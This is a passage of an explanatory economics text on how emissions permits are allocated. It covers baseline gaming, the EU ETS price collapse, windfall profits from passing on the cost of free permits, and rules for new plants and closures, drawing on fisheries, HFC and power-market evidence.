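Governments then added forecasts of economic growth, which could also be too high. Each state had a reason to be generous, since extra permits went to its own industry while the lower permit price affected the whole EU. The Commission reviewed the plans and made some governments reduce the number of permits, but it had no better plant data than they did.

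These errors mattered more because the EU's cap in the first phase was the sum of the national plans, so an exaggerated figure could raise the total number of permits. If a government instead fixes the cap first and every firm then exaggerates its past emissions by 5%, neither the cap nor any firm's share changes.

### The price collapse

For the first sixteen months of the scheme, nobody knew whether there were too many permits. The price reached about €30 in April 2006. At the end of that month, several countries published their plants' verified 2005 emissions, which were lower than traders had expected, and the price fell by more than half within weeks. The full data came out on 15 May. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement*, found that 2005 emissions had been about 4% below the number of permits given out, a surplus of roughly 80 million tonnes. Their 2008 version,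 *Over-allocation or abatement?*, puts the gap at about 3% for 2005 and 2006 together.

A surplus can arise because baselines were too high or because firms cut their emissions. Firms had good reason to cut in 2005, when the permit price was substantial. To separate the two causes, a researcher has to estimate what firms would have emitted without the scheme. Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, did this for each member state using historical data on industrial emissions. They concluded that there was over-allocation and abatement, along with some under-allocation and some "emissions inflation", meaning emissions above the estimated level. Their estimates depend on what industry emitted before 2005, which governments had measured badly, so it is hard to say how much of the surplus came from inflated baselines.

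A surplus of 3% was enough to make permits almost worthless because they expired at the end of the first phase, and by late 2007 firms had little time left to cut emissions. If there turned out to be too few permits, each missing tonne would cost a firm about €60, made up of the €40 penalty then in force and about €20 for a permit from the next phase to cover the shortfall. If there were even slightly too many, a spare permit had no use. A trader who saw a one in ten chance of a shortage would have paid about €6 for a permit. As further data confirmed the surplus, that chance shrank to almost nothing, and permits sold for a few cents at the end of 2007.

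At the same time, permits for 2008 were trading at around €20. If firms could have carried their spare permits into 2008, those permits would have been worth nearly as much, and firms would still have had a reason to cut emissions in 2007. But the surplus would have allowed extra emissions in 2008–12, when member states had to meet their targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The ban on banking made the first-phase price collapse, but it also kept the surplus out of the second phase.

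### Emitting more to earn a larger share

Firms that report their own past can exaggerate it. If they know early enough that a baseline is coming, they can also change it, by using more while it still counts. Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, a working paper, model this with two periods. In the first, firms are unregulated and each chooses its emissions, *e*. In the second, the government may open a permit market, which firms expect with probability *ω*. If it does, each firm gets free permits worth:

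*F* + *θe*

*F* is a fixed sum that does not depend on the firm's past, and *θ* is the value of the permits a firm earns for each tonne it emitted in the first period. Under grandfathering, *F* is zero and *θ* is positive. Under equal shares, *θ* is zero. If the government auctions all the permits, both are zero. Firms value a euro in the second period at *δ* euros today, where *δ* is slightly less than one.

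If no firm expected a market, each would emit until one more tonne added nothing to its profit. A firm that expects grandfathering also counts the permits that the extra tonne will earn, which are worth *δωθ* today. It keeps increasing its emissions until the last tonne loses it exactly that much:

marginal profit = −*δωθ*

So the prospect of a cap raises emissions above what they would have been if nobody had thought of regulating them. The effect is larger if the market is more likely or the permits are more valuable. In a version of the model with many years, the effect also grows as the market's opening date approaches.

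Suppose firms A and B from the previous section each emit 60 tonnes before the cap. Each now stands for many small firms, and going above 60 tonnes costs them as much as going the same distance below it. They see an even chance of a cap of 90 tonnes with a permit price of €40, and they value a euro received then at 86 cents today. A raises its emissions to 66 tonnes and B to 63, which brings the baseline to 129 tonnes. Each tonne in the baseline then earns 0.70 permits, worth about €28 in the market and €12 today after allowing for uncertainty and delay. The last extra tonne costs each group €12, so neither gains by emitting more.

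There are still only 90 permits to share. A's firms get about 46 and B's about 44. Each group would have received 45 if nobody had raced. A's firms have spent €36 to gain a permit that was worth €18 to them in advance. B's firms have spent €18 and lost a permit also worth €18 in advance. Both groups are worse off and emissions have risen by 7.5%, but no small firm could have done better by holding back alone.

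The result depends on firms being too small to affect the total, expecting the rule, and being free to use more. Costello and Grainger also assume that firms' earlier emissions do not affect the eventual cap. If they do, as when a government sets the cap by adding up firms' claims, the race can create extra permits and firms gain more from it. But a firm might fear that visibly higher emissions would bring a tighter cap or bad publicity, which the model leaves out.

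### Evidence from fishing and refrigerants

Costello and Grainger simulate a race for baselines among 4,898 vessels that fished the high seas in 2018. They use satellite tracking data to estimate each vessel's catch and infer its productivity. They then assume the vessels are certain that a future quota market will grant them $500 of fishing rights for each tonne caught beforehand, a third of the price of the fish. For any given number of fish in the sea, each vessel would catch 30% more.

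In the long run, the overfishing leaves the stock 45% smaller, the yearly catch 28% smaller and profits 50% smaller than with no regulation and no expectation of any. These losses are large, but the simulation assumes that the race lasts long enough for the stock to settle at its new level. Fishing is also hit unusually hard because boats that overfish reduce their own future catches, whereas a power station that burns more coal does not make the next tonne harder to burn.

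The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, requires countries to cut their use of HFCs, a group of refrigerants, from a baseline. For developed countries, the baseline used 2011–13, which had already passed. For China and many other developing countries, it used 2020–22, which was still to come. By 2020, some Chinese producers had sped up construction of HFC plants to be ready for those years and compete for larger quotas, according to China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020). These producers had seen prices rise under quotas on the previous generation of refrigerants.

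Reporters for the Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper, later interviewed companies in the industry and found that the main producers had tried to maximize sales in 2020–22 almost regardless of cost. The price of R32, a common HFC, fell so far that for three years companies lost money on every tonne. China froze capacity for five widely used HFCs at the end of December 2021, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, but two of the three baseline years were over by then.

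This race probably raised the total quota as well as the shares. The Chinese government's draft plan for its 2024 HFC quotas sets the national production baseline at average output in 2020–22 plus 65% of an older baseline for the previous generation of refrigerants. Every extra tonne of HFCs made in those three years therefore increased what the country may produce later. The evidence comes from trade and financial journalists, and their reports don't estimate how much producers would have made without the quota contest. Too many new plants could have driven prices down even without a baseline. Still, Chinese producers behaved much as the model predicts, and three years of selling at a loss are hard to explain unless they expected to earn the money back.

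There is little evidence that firms raised their carbon emissions to earn more permits. Costello and Grainger suggest that the EU may have caused extra emissions by announcing its market in 2001 and basing permits on emissions in 2001–04, but they call this anecdotal. National plans used different years, and a plan submitted on time in March 2004 could not have used emissions for the whole of that year. The "emissions inflation" that Anderson and his colleagues found in 2005–07 might mean that some firms expected those years to count in later allocations, but errors in the estimates would produce the same pattern. Costello and Grainger also cite a study in which fishing more than doubled in an area after the announcement that it would become a marine reserve. The study shows that people respond to coming rules, but those crews were about to lose access and were not trying to earn a quota.

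### Years that have already passed

The simplest protection is to use years that ended before anyone knew they would count. US regulators did this when they introduced quotas for halibut and sablefish, mostly caught off Alaska. Only owners and lessees of vessels that had landed these fish in 1988, 1989 or 1990 could get a quota, and its size depended on their highest landings between 1984 and 1990. The rule became final in 1993. Nash quotes the regulators' explanation that a later cut-off would have drawn new boats into the fishery and encouraged existing boats to use extreme methods to land more fish.

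People whose history did not match the chosen years lost out. Someone who bought a boat in 1991 got no quota for fishing it, and crew members who had worked on other people's boats throughout the 1980s got none either. Opponents sued because the law required regulators to consider present participation in the fishery. In 1996 a federal appeals court upheld the cut-off, partly because it accepted the argument about the race.

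Allocating permits by past use also works less well as more governments do it. Nash expects the first few schemes to take firms by surprise, after which the more sophisticated firms will start to prepare. Grainger says in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The benefits of flipping environmental market rules* (2023) that environmental markets are now so familiar that firms have already started. AI developers would be equally hard to surprise, because they can already read proposals for compute quotas. A regulator can use earlier years, before firms began preparing, but older data are patchier and the industry may have changed a great deal since then.

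### Averages and secret years

Averaging over more years reduces the waste from a race. If the baseline in the example were the average of three years instead of one, each tonne emitted in any of them would earn only a third as much. A's firms would emit about two extra tonnes in each year, at a total cost of about €13 instead of €36. But the extra emissions would still total about six tonnes, so averaging saves the firms money but does little to reduce emissions.

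Nash proposes making the criteria unpredictable within limits. One fishery might use the three years before its programme began, and another a five-year period that ended three years earlier. He acknowledges that a firm that knows some of the next ten years will count can raise its use in all of them. If the government draws one of those years at random, each extra tonne has a one in ten chance of counting, which gives it the same expected value as under a ten-year average. The draw adds luck to the outcome without weakening the incentive, unless firms are risk-averse. Secrecy helps only if firms do not know that a scheme is coming or which kind of activity it will measure.

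Postponing the choice of years also gives officials more discretion and gives firms a reason to lobby for the years that suit them. Nash warns that a legislature could hide favours to particular firms in a formula that looks fair.

### Independent data and a ban on revision

Independent data would have dealt with the EU's problem of exaggerated reports, but not with firms that really do emit more. To allocate permits by verified emissions, the EU would have had to monitor firms for at least a year first, and they would have known that those figures were likely to count. Regulators can instead use records collected earlier for another purpose, as the Americans did with fuel, but these may not cover every plant or measure quite the right thing.

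Allowing firms to appeal their allocations can make even good data less useful. In Britain, firms could appeal their initial allocations for the first phase. According to Costello and Grainger, Rode (2021) found that firms with financial ties to members of the House of Commons increased their shares on average. Abolishing appeals would also have a drawback, because they let a regulator correct honest mistakes.

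A government that fixes the baseline once also has to promise not to change it. If firms think a new allocation in five years will use more recent data, they will keep racing to raise their use after the market opens, as they do under updating. Keeping the promise is expensive if the first allocation was wrong. New Zealand gave its fishing companies rights to catch more fish than the sea could support and had to buy some of them back.

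In its plan for 2005–07, Germany wanted to take permits back from plants that produced less than they had forecast, but the Commission forbade it. An EU court overturned the Commission's decision in November 2007, when the permits were almost worthless. Taking permits back would have discouraged firms from exaggerating their forecasts, but also from cutting emissions by producing less.

### Rewarding low use

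Costello and Grainger propose making *θ* negative, so that firms get fewer free permits the more they emit before the market starts. They call this reverse grandfathering. If the permits a firm loses for each tonne emitted beforehand are worth exactly what that tonne would cost in the market, firms behave as if the cap were already in force. Reverse grandfathering also rewards firms that cut emissions early.

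The weakness is that firms can turn down the free permits. A firm with very high emissions might be due so few, or even a negative number, that it would do better to refuse them, emit as much as it likes and buy permits later. In the fishing simulation, no vessel accepts a rule that only takes rights away, so the regulator also has to offer each one a fixed amount. The best rule that needs no extra public money gives each participating vessel rights worth $809,000, minus $300 for every tonne it caught. Under this rule, fish stocks are 19% larger and profits 16% higher than with no regulation, before the market opens.

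About 81% of the vessel owners would prefer this to having no market. The other 19% are the most productive, with the largest catches and probably the most political influence. Governments have often used grandfathering to win the support of firms like these.

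## Estimating who profits from free permits

Firms with large past emissions tend to favor grandfathering, because the free permits can be worth far more than the cap costs them. The excess is a windfall profit, and its size depends mostly on how far firms can raise their prices to cover the value of permits they received for free.

### Charging for a free permit

Suppose a gas-fired power station burns €40 of fuel to generate one megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity. Without a cap, the operator gains by running the plant whenever electricity sells for more than €40 per MWh. Under a cap, the plant emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 for each MWh and uses up permits to cover them. If a permit for one tonne costs €20, the operator could sell those permits for €8.

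Suppose electricity sells for €45. Running the plant earns €5 after fuel, but switching it off and selling the unused permits earns €8. The operator will therefore run the plant only if electricity sells for at least €48, whether it bought its permits or got them free.

Wholesale electricity markets pay every generator the same price in a given hour, roughly the running cost of the most expensive plant needed to meet demand (the marginal plant). If that is the gas plant, the price rises from €40 to €48, and every other generator also receives the extra €8. This is what each type of plant gains or loses per MWh:

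| Plant | Emissions per MWh | Value of the permits it uses | Change in profit if permits are free | Change in profit if it buys them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.4 tonnes | €8 | +€8 | €0 |
| Coal | 0.9 tonnes | €18 | +€8 | −€10 |
| Nuclear | 0 | €0 | +€8 | +€8 |

Customers pay €8 more in both cases. The higher price gives them a reason to use less electricity, which is part of how a cap works at low cost, so the price rise is not evidence that the market has failed.

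Auctioning removes the windfalls of the gas and coal plants but not the nuclear plant's €8, because the nuclear plant needs no permits. A government that wants that money has to tax it separately. Taxing new nuclear plants too would cancel the carbon price's reward for building them. *Options to address concerns regarding EU ETS–induced increases in power prices* (Sijm, Hers and Wetzelaer) therefore counts as windfalls only the changes in profit on plants whose owners invested before the government decided on the scheme, since later investors knew about the carbon price and could allow for it.

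### Why the price may rise by less

In the example, pass-through (the share of the permit cost that appears in the price) is 100%. It can be lower even if every generator adds the full cost of its permits to its bids. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector*, call the share of the permit cost that generators add to their bids the "add-on" rate, and the share that ends up in the market price the "work-on" rate.

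The two rates differ when the carbon price changes which plant is the most expensive. Suppose fuel costs €25 per MWh at a coal plant and €33 at a gas plant, and demand is high enough to need both. Without a cap, the gas plant sets the price at €33. With permits at €20 per tonne, the coal plant costs €43 and the gas plant €41, so the coal plant sets the price at €43. The coal plant adds all €18 of its permit cost to its bid, but the price rises by only €10, a work-on rate of 56%. If both plants have to buy their permits, the coal plant's profit falls by €8 per MWh and the gas plant's rises by €2.

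Customers can also limit the price rise by using less electricity, so that the most expensive plant no longer has to run. Generators may also choose not to charge customers for the full value of the permits, perhaps because they fear that the government will intervene if their profits look excessive.

### Germany and the Netherlands

In one of their two estimates of pass-through, Sijm and his colleagues used the prices at which traders in 2005 bought electricity for delivery in 2006. They subtracted the cost of coal or gas from each day's price and measured how closely the remainder followed the cost of permits. Sijm, Hers and Wetzelaer later repeated this estimate for 2005 and 2006 with a different statistical method.

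| Market | Plant assumed to set the price | 2005, first estimate | 2005, later estimate | 2006, later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, peak hours | Coal | 117% | 60% | 57% |
| Germany, off-peak | Coal | 60% | 41% | 64% |
| Netherlands, peak hours | Gas | 78% | 134% | 110% |
| Netherlands, off-peak | Coal | 80% | 40% | 38% |

*CO2 cost pass through and windfall profits in the power sector* is usually quoted as finding pass-through of 60–100%, the range in the published abstract and in the June 2006 working paper by Sijm and colleagues. That range omits the German peak figure of 117%, which the researchers thought was too high because rising gas prices were also pushing up electricity prices. The abstract of a preprint gives 40–100%, a range that probably comes from an earlier draft. Estimates that used only the first seven months of 2005 were lower, at 38% for Dutch peak hours,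 which may mean that traders took time to learn to price the permits.

The two sets of 2005 figures show how much the estimates depend on the method. The first estimate used the levels of prices and costs, while the later one used their daily changes. The 2006 article had warned against using daily changes because traders did not update all their reported prices every day, which in a simple case would halve the estimated pass-through. The later study also assumed a less efficient coal plant, which raises the assumed permit cost and so lowers the estimated share passed on. These differences could explain why the later figures are lower for coal, but not why they are higher for gas.

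Permit costs also explained only 20–38% of the variation in the later data. Both studies assume that a single type of plant sets the price in all peak or all off-peak hours, and that fuel and carbon costs were the only influences on prices that changed. Relying on any one of these percentages would be unwise. The general claim that generators charged for free permits has better support, because power industry representatives confirmed it in interviews and presentations.

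For the second approach, Sijm and his colleagues compared hourly German electricity prices from January 2005 to March 2006 with prices in the same hour of 2004, after correcting for the price of coal. In January 2005 electricity prices did not yet fully reflect the cost of permits, but soon afterwards the two moved closely together. In September 2005, as Germans debated whether companies should charge customers for permits they had received free, generators became more cautious. Their managers then appear to have decided to defend the practice publicly, and traders went back to charging the full cost. Pass-through was lower at night, probably because restarting a power station is expensive, so operators will accept a low price to keep it running.

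The higher wholesale price took longer to reach customers. Sijm, Hers and Wetzelaer compared retail prices with those of 2004, after removing taxes and fuel costs. They estimated that German households paid about 11% of the full permit cost in 2005 and 44% in 2006, while large industrial customers paid 10% and then 63%. These estimates are rough because they include price changes with other causes, such as higher distribution costs.

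### Better data from Spain

Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant (2014) avoided some of these problems in *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets*. They had hourly data on the Spanish wholesale market from 2004 to early 2006, including the bids of individual generating units. This let them estimate which plant set the price in each hour and how much it emitted, instead of assuming that it burned coal or gas.

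A higher permit price can also complicate the estimate by changing which plant sets the electricity price, and with it the emissions rate. Fabra and Reguant therefore used only the variation in permit costs that came from the permit price, which a single Spanish company could hardly influence.

They found that electricity prices rose by an average of about 80 cents for each extra euro of emissions costs, and by close to the full euro when demand was high. The bids also suggested that companies treated the market price of a permit as a cost even though they had received most of their permits free. This agrees with Reguant's earlier work with Ellerman on when Spanish coal plants ran.

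Firms in many other markets absorb part of a cost increase to avoid losing customers. Spanish generators had little reason to, because customers hardly respond to the hourly price and the permit cost affected all fossil-fuel plants at once. They also submitted new bids every day, so changing prices cost them almost nothing. The evidence from Spain is more convincing than the German and Dutch estimates, but it covers a short period in one country.

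### How much the power companies gained

To turn pass-through into profits, Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen used a computer model of the electricity markets of Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. They assumed that permits cost €20 and that companies got 90% of the permits they needed free. The figures are in billions of euros a year:

| Assumptions | Change in profit if companies buy all their permits | Extra profit from free permits | Total |
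|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive market, demand does not respond to price | +5.9 | +7.7 | +13.6 |
| Competitive market, demand responds strongly | +1.7 | +6.3 | +8.0 |
| Large companies hold back output, demand responds weakly | −0.1 | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Large companies hold back output, demand responds strongly | −0.5 | +5.3 | +4.8 |

In the first row, the companies' profits roughly double. The total varies much more with the assumptions than the gain from free permits does. That gain is between €5.3 billion and €7.7 billion in all four cases. In a competitive market, the industry would have gained even if it had bought every permit, because plants with high emissions often set the price, which nuclear plants and cleaner fossil-fuel plants also received.

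When companies had to buy permits, E.ON in Germany and EDF in France did best because a large share of their power was nuclear. STEAG, a German company that burned only coal, lost money, as did Vattenfall Europe, which burned a lot of lignite, an even dirtier fuel. When permits were free, almost every company gained, and those that burned the most coal benefited most from the permits themselves.

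Estimates for single countries are even further apart. Those for the Netherlands range from €19 million to more than €1 billion a year. The consultancy Frontier Economics got the lowest figure by assuming that companies had sold 90% of their 2005 electricity in 2003 and 2004, when permits were cheap and companies passed on less of their cost. That assumption might be reasonable for 2005 but not for later years, as new contracts would reflect the higher permit price. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen put the figure for a typical year at €300–600 million, roughly half the value of the free permits. For Germany, the environmental group WWF estimated €4–8 billion a year, depending on whether gas or coal plants set the price.

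These figures all cover the first years of a scheme, when companies mostly run power stations built before it began. Later, companies have to build new plants, and competition should push the electricity price towards the cost of building them. If new plants are cheap and clean, that price may include little or no carbon cost, and the older plants' windfalls will shrink.

### Industry and the €50 billion estimate

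Manufacturers can gain from free permits for the same reason, but it is much harder to measure how much of the permit cost they pass on in the price of steel or cement. The best-known estimate comes from the Dutch consultancy CE Delft. In *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019*, de Bruyn, Juijn and Schep (2021) estimate that 15 industrial sectors in 19 countries gained €30.9–50.7 billion over those twelve years, in 2019 prices. Carbon Market Watch, which campaigns against free allocation, commissioned the study. Its briefing, *The Phantom Leakage* (2021), gave the range as windfalls of "up to 50 billion euros", a figure the group was still using in 2026.

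The estimate has three components, again in billions of euros:

| Sector | Surplus permits | Cheap foreign credits | Pass-through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel | −0.7 | 0.9 | 11.7–16.0 | 11.9–16.1 |
| Cement | 3.1 | 0.6 | 3.4–6.6 | 7.1–10.3 |
| Refineries | −1.8 | 0.6 | 7.1–12.5 | 6.0–11.3 |
| Petrochemicals | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3–4.0 | 2.3–4.9 |
| All 15 sectors | 1.6 | 3.0 | 26.3–46.1 | 30.9–50.7 |

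For the first component, de Bruyn and his colleagues subtracted each sector's emissions from its free permits and multiplied the difference by that year's average permit price. By 2012, industry had gained more than €8 billion from its surplus. From 2013, the sectors as a group received fewer free permits than they needed, and the cost of the shortfall cancelled most of the earlier gain. Even so, 63% of plants received enough free permits over the twelve years to cover all their emissions.

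Steelworks produce waste gases that power stations often burn to make electricity. The steelworks receive the free permits for these gases, but the emissions appear in the power stations' accounts. CE Delft corrected for this by removing 608 million permits, which reduced the surplus from 645 million to 37 million.

The second component arose because firms could cover some of their emissions with credits from Kyoto Protocol projects that cut emissions elsewhere. These credits cost much less than EU permits, so a firm could use them and sell or keep its free permits. CE Delft assumed that after 2012 firms used as many credits as they were allowed, which is nearly right, since they had used 96% of the limit by June 2020.

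Pass-through accounts for 85–91% of the total. To estimate it, de Bruyn and his colleagues multiplied a sector's emissions by the permit price and by an assumed pass-through rate. In 2019, when the average permit price was about €25, a steelworks emitting a million tonnes would have gained nearly €19 million at the 75% rate used in the higher estimate. They then subtracted the profit that firms would have lost to foreign competitors by raising their prices, which reduced the gain by about 7%.

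### What critics say about the industry figure

If pass-through in industry had been zero, the gain would have been about €4.6 billion. Most of the estimated gain therefore depends on the assumed pass-through rates, which CE Delft took mainly from its own 2016 literature review. The lower and higher estimates use rates of 55% and 75% for steel, 20% and 39% for cement, and 40% and 70% for refineries. There is little evidence for some of the rates. The average rate for bricks comes from two studies, and the one for flat glass comes from a single study that forecast pass-through instead of measuring it.

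Companies have objected that they do not charge customers for free permits. De Bruyn and his colleagues reply that companies can profit from them unintentionally. Under benchmarking, an inefficient plant has to buy some of its permits. If that plant is the marginal supplier, the price has to cover the cost of those permits, and more efficient rivals receive the higher price too. The same argument applies to the gas and coal plants above. It is strong when all suppliers sell the same product and have little spare capacity, but weaker when the marginal supplier is a foreign producer that pays no carbon price.

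The steel industry made a second objection in a study by the consultancy NERA for EUROFER, the industry's European association. The study criticized CE Delft's earlier estimates for ignoring lost market share, so CE Delft included a correction in the 2021 version. For lack of detailed European estimates, CE Delft based the correction on estimates of how readily American buyers switch between domestic and imported goods. It also assumed that total European demand stays the same when prices rise. Several studies of actual trade and production since 2005 have found little or no loss to foreign competitors, so the correction may be too large. But permits were cheap for most of those years, and losses may be larger at €70.

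Karsten Neuhoff, who helped produce the German and Dutch power estimates, and Robert Ritz have stressed how uncertain the evidence on industrial pass-through is. CE Delft cites this as a reason for using only its minimum and average rates. Other published estimates put pass-through at 100% for steel and refineries, so the total could exceed €50 billion, despite the "up to" in the headline.

The estimate also leaves out what firms spent on cutting emissions and on higher electricity bills. Power companies were passing on their own permit costs, so the increase in bills could be large for a firm that uses a lot of electricity. De Bruyn and his colleagues expect these costs to be fairly small overall, though not for every firm. A full estimate of a firm's gain would subtract them and add any compensation the firm received for electricity costs.

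Airlines, by contrast, received fewer free permits than they needed after joining the EU ETS in 2012. CE Delft estimated that they lost about €150 million overall, even though it assumed that they passed on 60% of their carbon costs. Large gains are plausible for most of the industrial sectors, but the range from €31 billion to €51 billion covers only part of the uncertainty.

### How many free permits would have been enough

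A government may want to compensate firms for the cost of a cap without giving them a windfall. Let *ρ* be pass-through and *F* the share of an industry's emissions for which it receives free permits. For each euro of permit costs, the industry recovers *ρ* from its customers and *F* from the government, so it breaks even when:

*F* = 1 − *ρ*

An industry that passes on 85% of its costs needs free permits for only about 15% of its emissions. If it gets permits for all of them, customers and the government together pay it €1.85 for each euro of cost. (The formula ignores profits on lost sales, so the true share would be a little higher.)

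Using a model of the whole economy, Lans Bovenberg and Lawrence Goulder found in *Neutralizing the Adverse Industry Impacts of CO2 Abatement Policies* (2001) that the government could protect the profits of American coal, oil and gas producers by giving them only a small share of the permits. Customers have few immediate substitutes for fossil fuels, while producers can cut output relatively easily, so producers pass most of the cost on to customers. The cap also makes the industry sell less at a higher price, much as a cartel would, and free permits let producers keep the proceeds.

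Goulder later extended the analysis with Marc Hafstead and Michael Dworsky in *Impacts of alternative emissions allowance allocation methods under a federal cap-and-trade program* (2010). They found that giving away less than 15% of the permits would generally prevent losses in the eight industries that stood to lose the most. Giving away all of them could more than double profits in some of those industries.

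Dallas Burtraw and Karen Palmer (2008) found in *Compensation Rules for Climate Policy in the Electricity Sector* that permits could be worth far more to the American electricity industry than the cap would cost it. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen cite a similar estimate for Britain from a 2005 report to the government by IPA Energy Consulting, which assumed a permit price of €15. Power companies emitted 157 million tonnes a year and received 134 million free permits. The consultants calculated that 45 million would have been enough for the industry to break even. They estimated its profit from the scheme at £800 million a year, close to the value of the other 89 million permits.

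These results are averages for whole industries, and some firms in an industry can lose heavily while others gain. Suppose the plants in the first example generate 100 MWh in total, with 30 from coal, 40 from gas and 30 from nuclear. They emit 43 tonnes, so at €20 each the permits are worth €860, and the price rise brings the plants an extra €800. If they have to buy all their permits, they lose €60 overall. The government could make up that loss by giving them three free permits, or 7% of the total.

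But the nuclear plant's owner gains €240 and will not share it with the coal plant's owner, who loses €300. To compensate the coal plant, the government must give it 15 permits, or 35% of the total. If the government can't single out the losers and has to give every fossil-fuel plant permits for the same share of its past emissions, that share must be 56% to cover the coal plant's loss. The gas plant then receives about nine permits that it does not need.

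The answer depends on what a government means by fully compensating firms, and on how well it can identify the losers. Companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate their losses, and those that gain are unlikely to say so. But even the crudest rule in the example gives away little more than half of the permits, while EU governments gave power companies nearly all the permits they needed. The EU has since made most power stations buy their permits, partly because of these windfalls.

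### Where the windfall disappears

Companies can earn a windfall by passing on the opportunity cost of free permits only if that cost is real and prices can rise. Where a regulated tariff counts free permits as costing nothing, customers receive the permits' value through cheaper electricity. A company with surplus permits could still profit by selling them, unless the regulator makes it hand over the proceeds.

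Updating can remove the opportunity cost. Suppose the gas plant expects each MWh it generates this year to earn it 0.4 free permits next year. Generating a MWh then uses €8 of permits and earns back almost as much, so the operator will again accept about €40, as if there were no cap. If other fossil-fuel plants also earn back the permits they use, the price hardly rises, and neither the fossil-fuel plants nor the nuclear plant receives a windfall. If the gas plant earns back only half the permits it uses, the price rises by about €4.

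Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen suggested that some generators may have passed on less than the full permit cost in 2005 because they expected their current output to count in later allocations. De Bruyn and his colleagues accept that tying industrial permits more closely to output would reduce windfalls, but point out that customers would then have less reason to choose low-carbon products.

Foreign competition can hold the price down even if permits keep their full opportunity cost. Suppose a steelmaker emits two tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, which uses €40 of permits, and imports keep the price of steel at €500 a tonne. Its other running costs are €470 a tonne. If it has a fixed number of free permits, it earns €30 for each tonne it makes, just as it did before the cap. But it could earn €40 by making nothing and selling the permits. The free permits leave its owners slightly better off than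 before, but they do not protect jobs or keep production in Europe. To do that, the government would have to take permits away from plants that close or cut their output.

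## Providing for new entrants and closures

A company that builds a plant after the baseline period has no past use, so under grandfathering it gets no free permits. If the government lets a company keep its permits after closing a plant, the company can sell them all because it no longer needs them.

In the US sulphur dioxide market, most power stations that opened after Congress fixed the baseline had to buy all their permits, while the owners of closed plants went on receiving theirs. To make sure that newcomers could find permits to buy, Congress had the EPA hold back 2.8% of the total, mostly for a yearly auction. By contrast, according to Ellerman's *New Entrant and Closure Provisions* (2006), all 25 EU member states at the time set aside some permits for new plants, and most stopped giving permits to plants that closed.

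The timetable explains part of the difference. Congress allocated sulphur permits for many years at once. Neuhoff, Keats Martínez and Sato (2006) point out in *Allocation, incentives and distortions* that EU governments negotiated their caps one phase at a time, so they had to allocate permits the same way. Each phase needed a new list of plants, and a government that wanted to let owners keep the permits of closed plants would have had to list plants that had already closed.

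### The European reserves

In the first two phases, each member state ran its own new entrants' reserve, which usually held a few percent of its permits. Most states gave out the reserved permits first come, first served. Once the reserve was empty, later entrants had to buy permits on the market, even if their plants were cleaner than those of earlier applicants. Germany, however, promised to arrange for the purchase of extra permits if its reserve ran out. A government could sell or cancel any permits left over at the end of the phase.

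A new plant has no record of output or emissions, so officials had to estimate what it would need. They typically multiplied its capacity by an assumed number of running hours and an assumed emissions rate. Denmark gave every new power station 1,710 permits a year for each megawatt of capacity, which is what an efficient gas plant would use in 5,000 hours. Germany's rates varied by fuel. A new coal plant could get permits for up to 750 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, about twice the 365 grams for a gas plant. In both countries, a plant's allocation stayed the same however much it produced, unless it closed.

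The EU replaced the national reserves in 2013 with a single one, which held 5% of all permits for 2013–20. The EU used 300 million of these permits to fund carbon capture and renewable energy projects. New factories got free permits under the same benchmarks in every country, but new power stations got none for the electricity they generated. Much of the reserve went unused.

The present reserve, for 2021–30, began with permits left over from the previous phase and 200 million from the Commission's stock of surplus permits. It supplies new factories and existing ones that expand. A new factory's free permits depend on its output in its first full year, and a plant that stops operating gets no more. According to CE Delft's *Delaying the phase out of free EU ETS allowances* (2026), current law ends free permits by 2034 in industries covered by the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge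 the EU is introducing on the carbon in certain imports.

### How free permits pay for a coal plant

Suppose a company is choosing which kind of power station to build and a permit costs €20. A coal plant would emit 0.75 tonnes of CO2 per MWh and a gas plant 0.35 tonnes. The wind farm in this example needs no permits and receives none. These are the costs per MWh over the life of each plant:

| | Coal | Gas | Wind |
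|---|---|---|---|
| Building the plant | €16 | €8 | €44 |
| Fuel | €17 | €30 | €0 |
| Permits the plant uses | €15 | €7 | €0 |
| Total if the company buys its permits | €48 | €45 | €44 |
| Total with 0.35 free permits per MWh for coal and gas | €41 | €38 | €44 |
| Total with free permits for all of a plant's emissions | €33 | €38 | €44 |

If the company has to buy its permits, it builds the wind farm. If fossil-fuel plants all get the same number of free permits per MWh, it builds the gas plant. If each plant gets enough free permits to cover its own emissions, the company builds the coal plant, as it would have done without a cap. An 800 MW coal plant that runs 7,500 hours a year would emit 4.5 million tonnes, so its free permits would be worth €90 million a year, nearly as much as the annualised building cost of €96 million.

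Ellerman's model shows where this subsidy enters the company's decision. The company will build the coal plant if it expects the average price of electricity to cover:

fuel + permits used + (building cost − free permits)

In this example, the total is 17 + 15 + (16 − 15), or €33 per MWh. Without free permits it would be €48. Once the plant is running, its free permits are fixed, so they do not affect how much it generates or how far it cuts emissions. Ellerman concludes that the only direct effect of giving entrants free permits is that companies build too much capacity.

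In his model, a company gets the same number of permits for a given capacity whatever plant it chooses. Denmark's rule worked roughly this way. Germany's rule could give a company more permits for choosing a dirtier fuel, so it also influenced what kind of plant the company built. *Options to address concerns regarding EU ETS–induced increases in power prices* by Sijm and colleagues similarly describes free permits that depend on fuel as a capacity subsidy that favours high-emitting plants.

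Free permits were valuable even for gas plants. At €20 a permit, Denmark's allocation was worth €34,200 a year per MW. Ellerman assumed that a gas plant cost €600,000 per MW to build and that the owner had to recover 15% of this, or €90,000, each year. The free permits would cover 38% of that yearly cost. (He gives the yearly cost as €75,000 and the share as almost half, which does not match his own assumptions.) *New Entrant Allocation in the Nordic Energy Sectors* compared what two hypothetical plants would receive in different member states, and found that a year's free permits were worth about as much as the yearly cost of the investment. Countries that shared an electricity market therefore had a reason to match each other's allocations, because a company could build its plant across the border.

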